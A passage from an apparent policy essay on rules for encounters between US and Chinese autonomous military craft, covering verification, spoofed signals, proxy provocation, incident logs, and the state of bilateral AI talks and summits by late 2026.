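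Nobody can inspect a craft's software from outside, which would be a serious problem for a treaty that limited what the software contained. Horowitz and Scharre answer that a rule about behaviour needs no inspection, because other states can watch what a craft does. This works well in peacetime, but a craft that has kept its distance for years may have a wartime mode, and its owner can install new software overnight. A rival's clean record is therefore a reason to expect fewer accidents, but it does little to justify leaving a fleet undefended.

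States can fake identifying signals too. Horowitz and Scharre want rules under which cheating automatically hurts the cheater, as it does under the ban on feigning surrender. If an army feigns surrender, its enemy soon stops accepting real surrenders. Similarly, a navy that disguised an attack boat as a survey craft would gain one surprise and endanger all its real survey craft. That risk deters a state that expects to keep using the sea, but not a group that plans a single attack.

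Such groups will not sign any agreement, and neither will some of the militias that states use as proxies. The measures a state takes alone still apply when its weapons meet theirs. Human approval is especially useful here, because a group might want to provoke a war between two states. It could do so by firing on red's patrol boat from a drone that copied blue's signals, if red's weapons automatically fired back at blue. Blue would then need to convince red that it was innocent. According to Lawfare, lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still without agreed rules. Logs that both sides had promised to keep would give an innocent government evidence to present.

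### What diplomacy had produced by late 2026

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The next summit to produce something on AI incidents was in Washington in September 2026. Lonergan's comparison of the two governments' summaries shows that the American one announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for very advanced AI, while the Chinese one affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the channel have no means of enforcement or verification.

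It is doubtful that the channel would cover a clash between patrol boats. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models, and a boat that follows a few fixed rules may not contain a model. Public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, and as of 17 November the first talks had not yet begun.

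A planned agreement between the two militaries looks more relevant. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, "as soon as possible" according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Officers from both sides met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Chinese defence ministry, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), spoke of avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. The Russian magazine Profil, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that by 15 November disagreements within the American administration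 were slowing progress on the memorandum.

Unofficial talks have gone into more detail. Jiang made the hotline proposal in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different amounts of autonomy. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas, but there is some interest within the Chinese military. In 2020, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo called for confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

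The wider summits have been less productive. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in the Netherlands in 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed blueprint from the Seoul summit in 2024, and neither China nor the United States signed the declaration at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026. These texts, like the American-led Political Declaration, are voluntary and contain general principles.

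None of these talks has produced rules for what two autonomous craft should do when they meet. The 2014 encounter code would be an obvious starting point, since China, Russia and the United States have all joined it and it already covers distances, speeds and signals. However, its rules on radio language assume that there is a person on board to speak.
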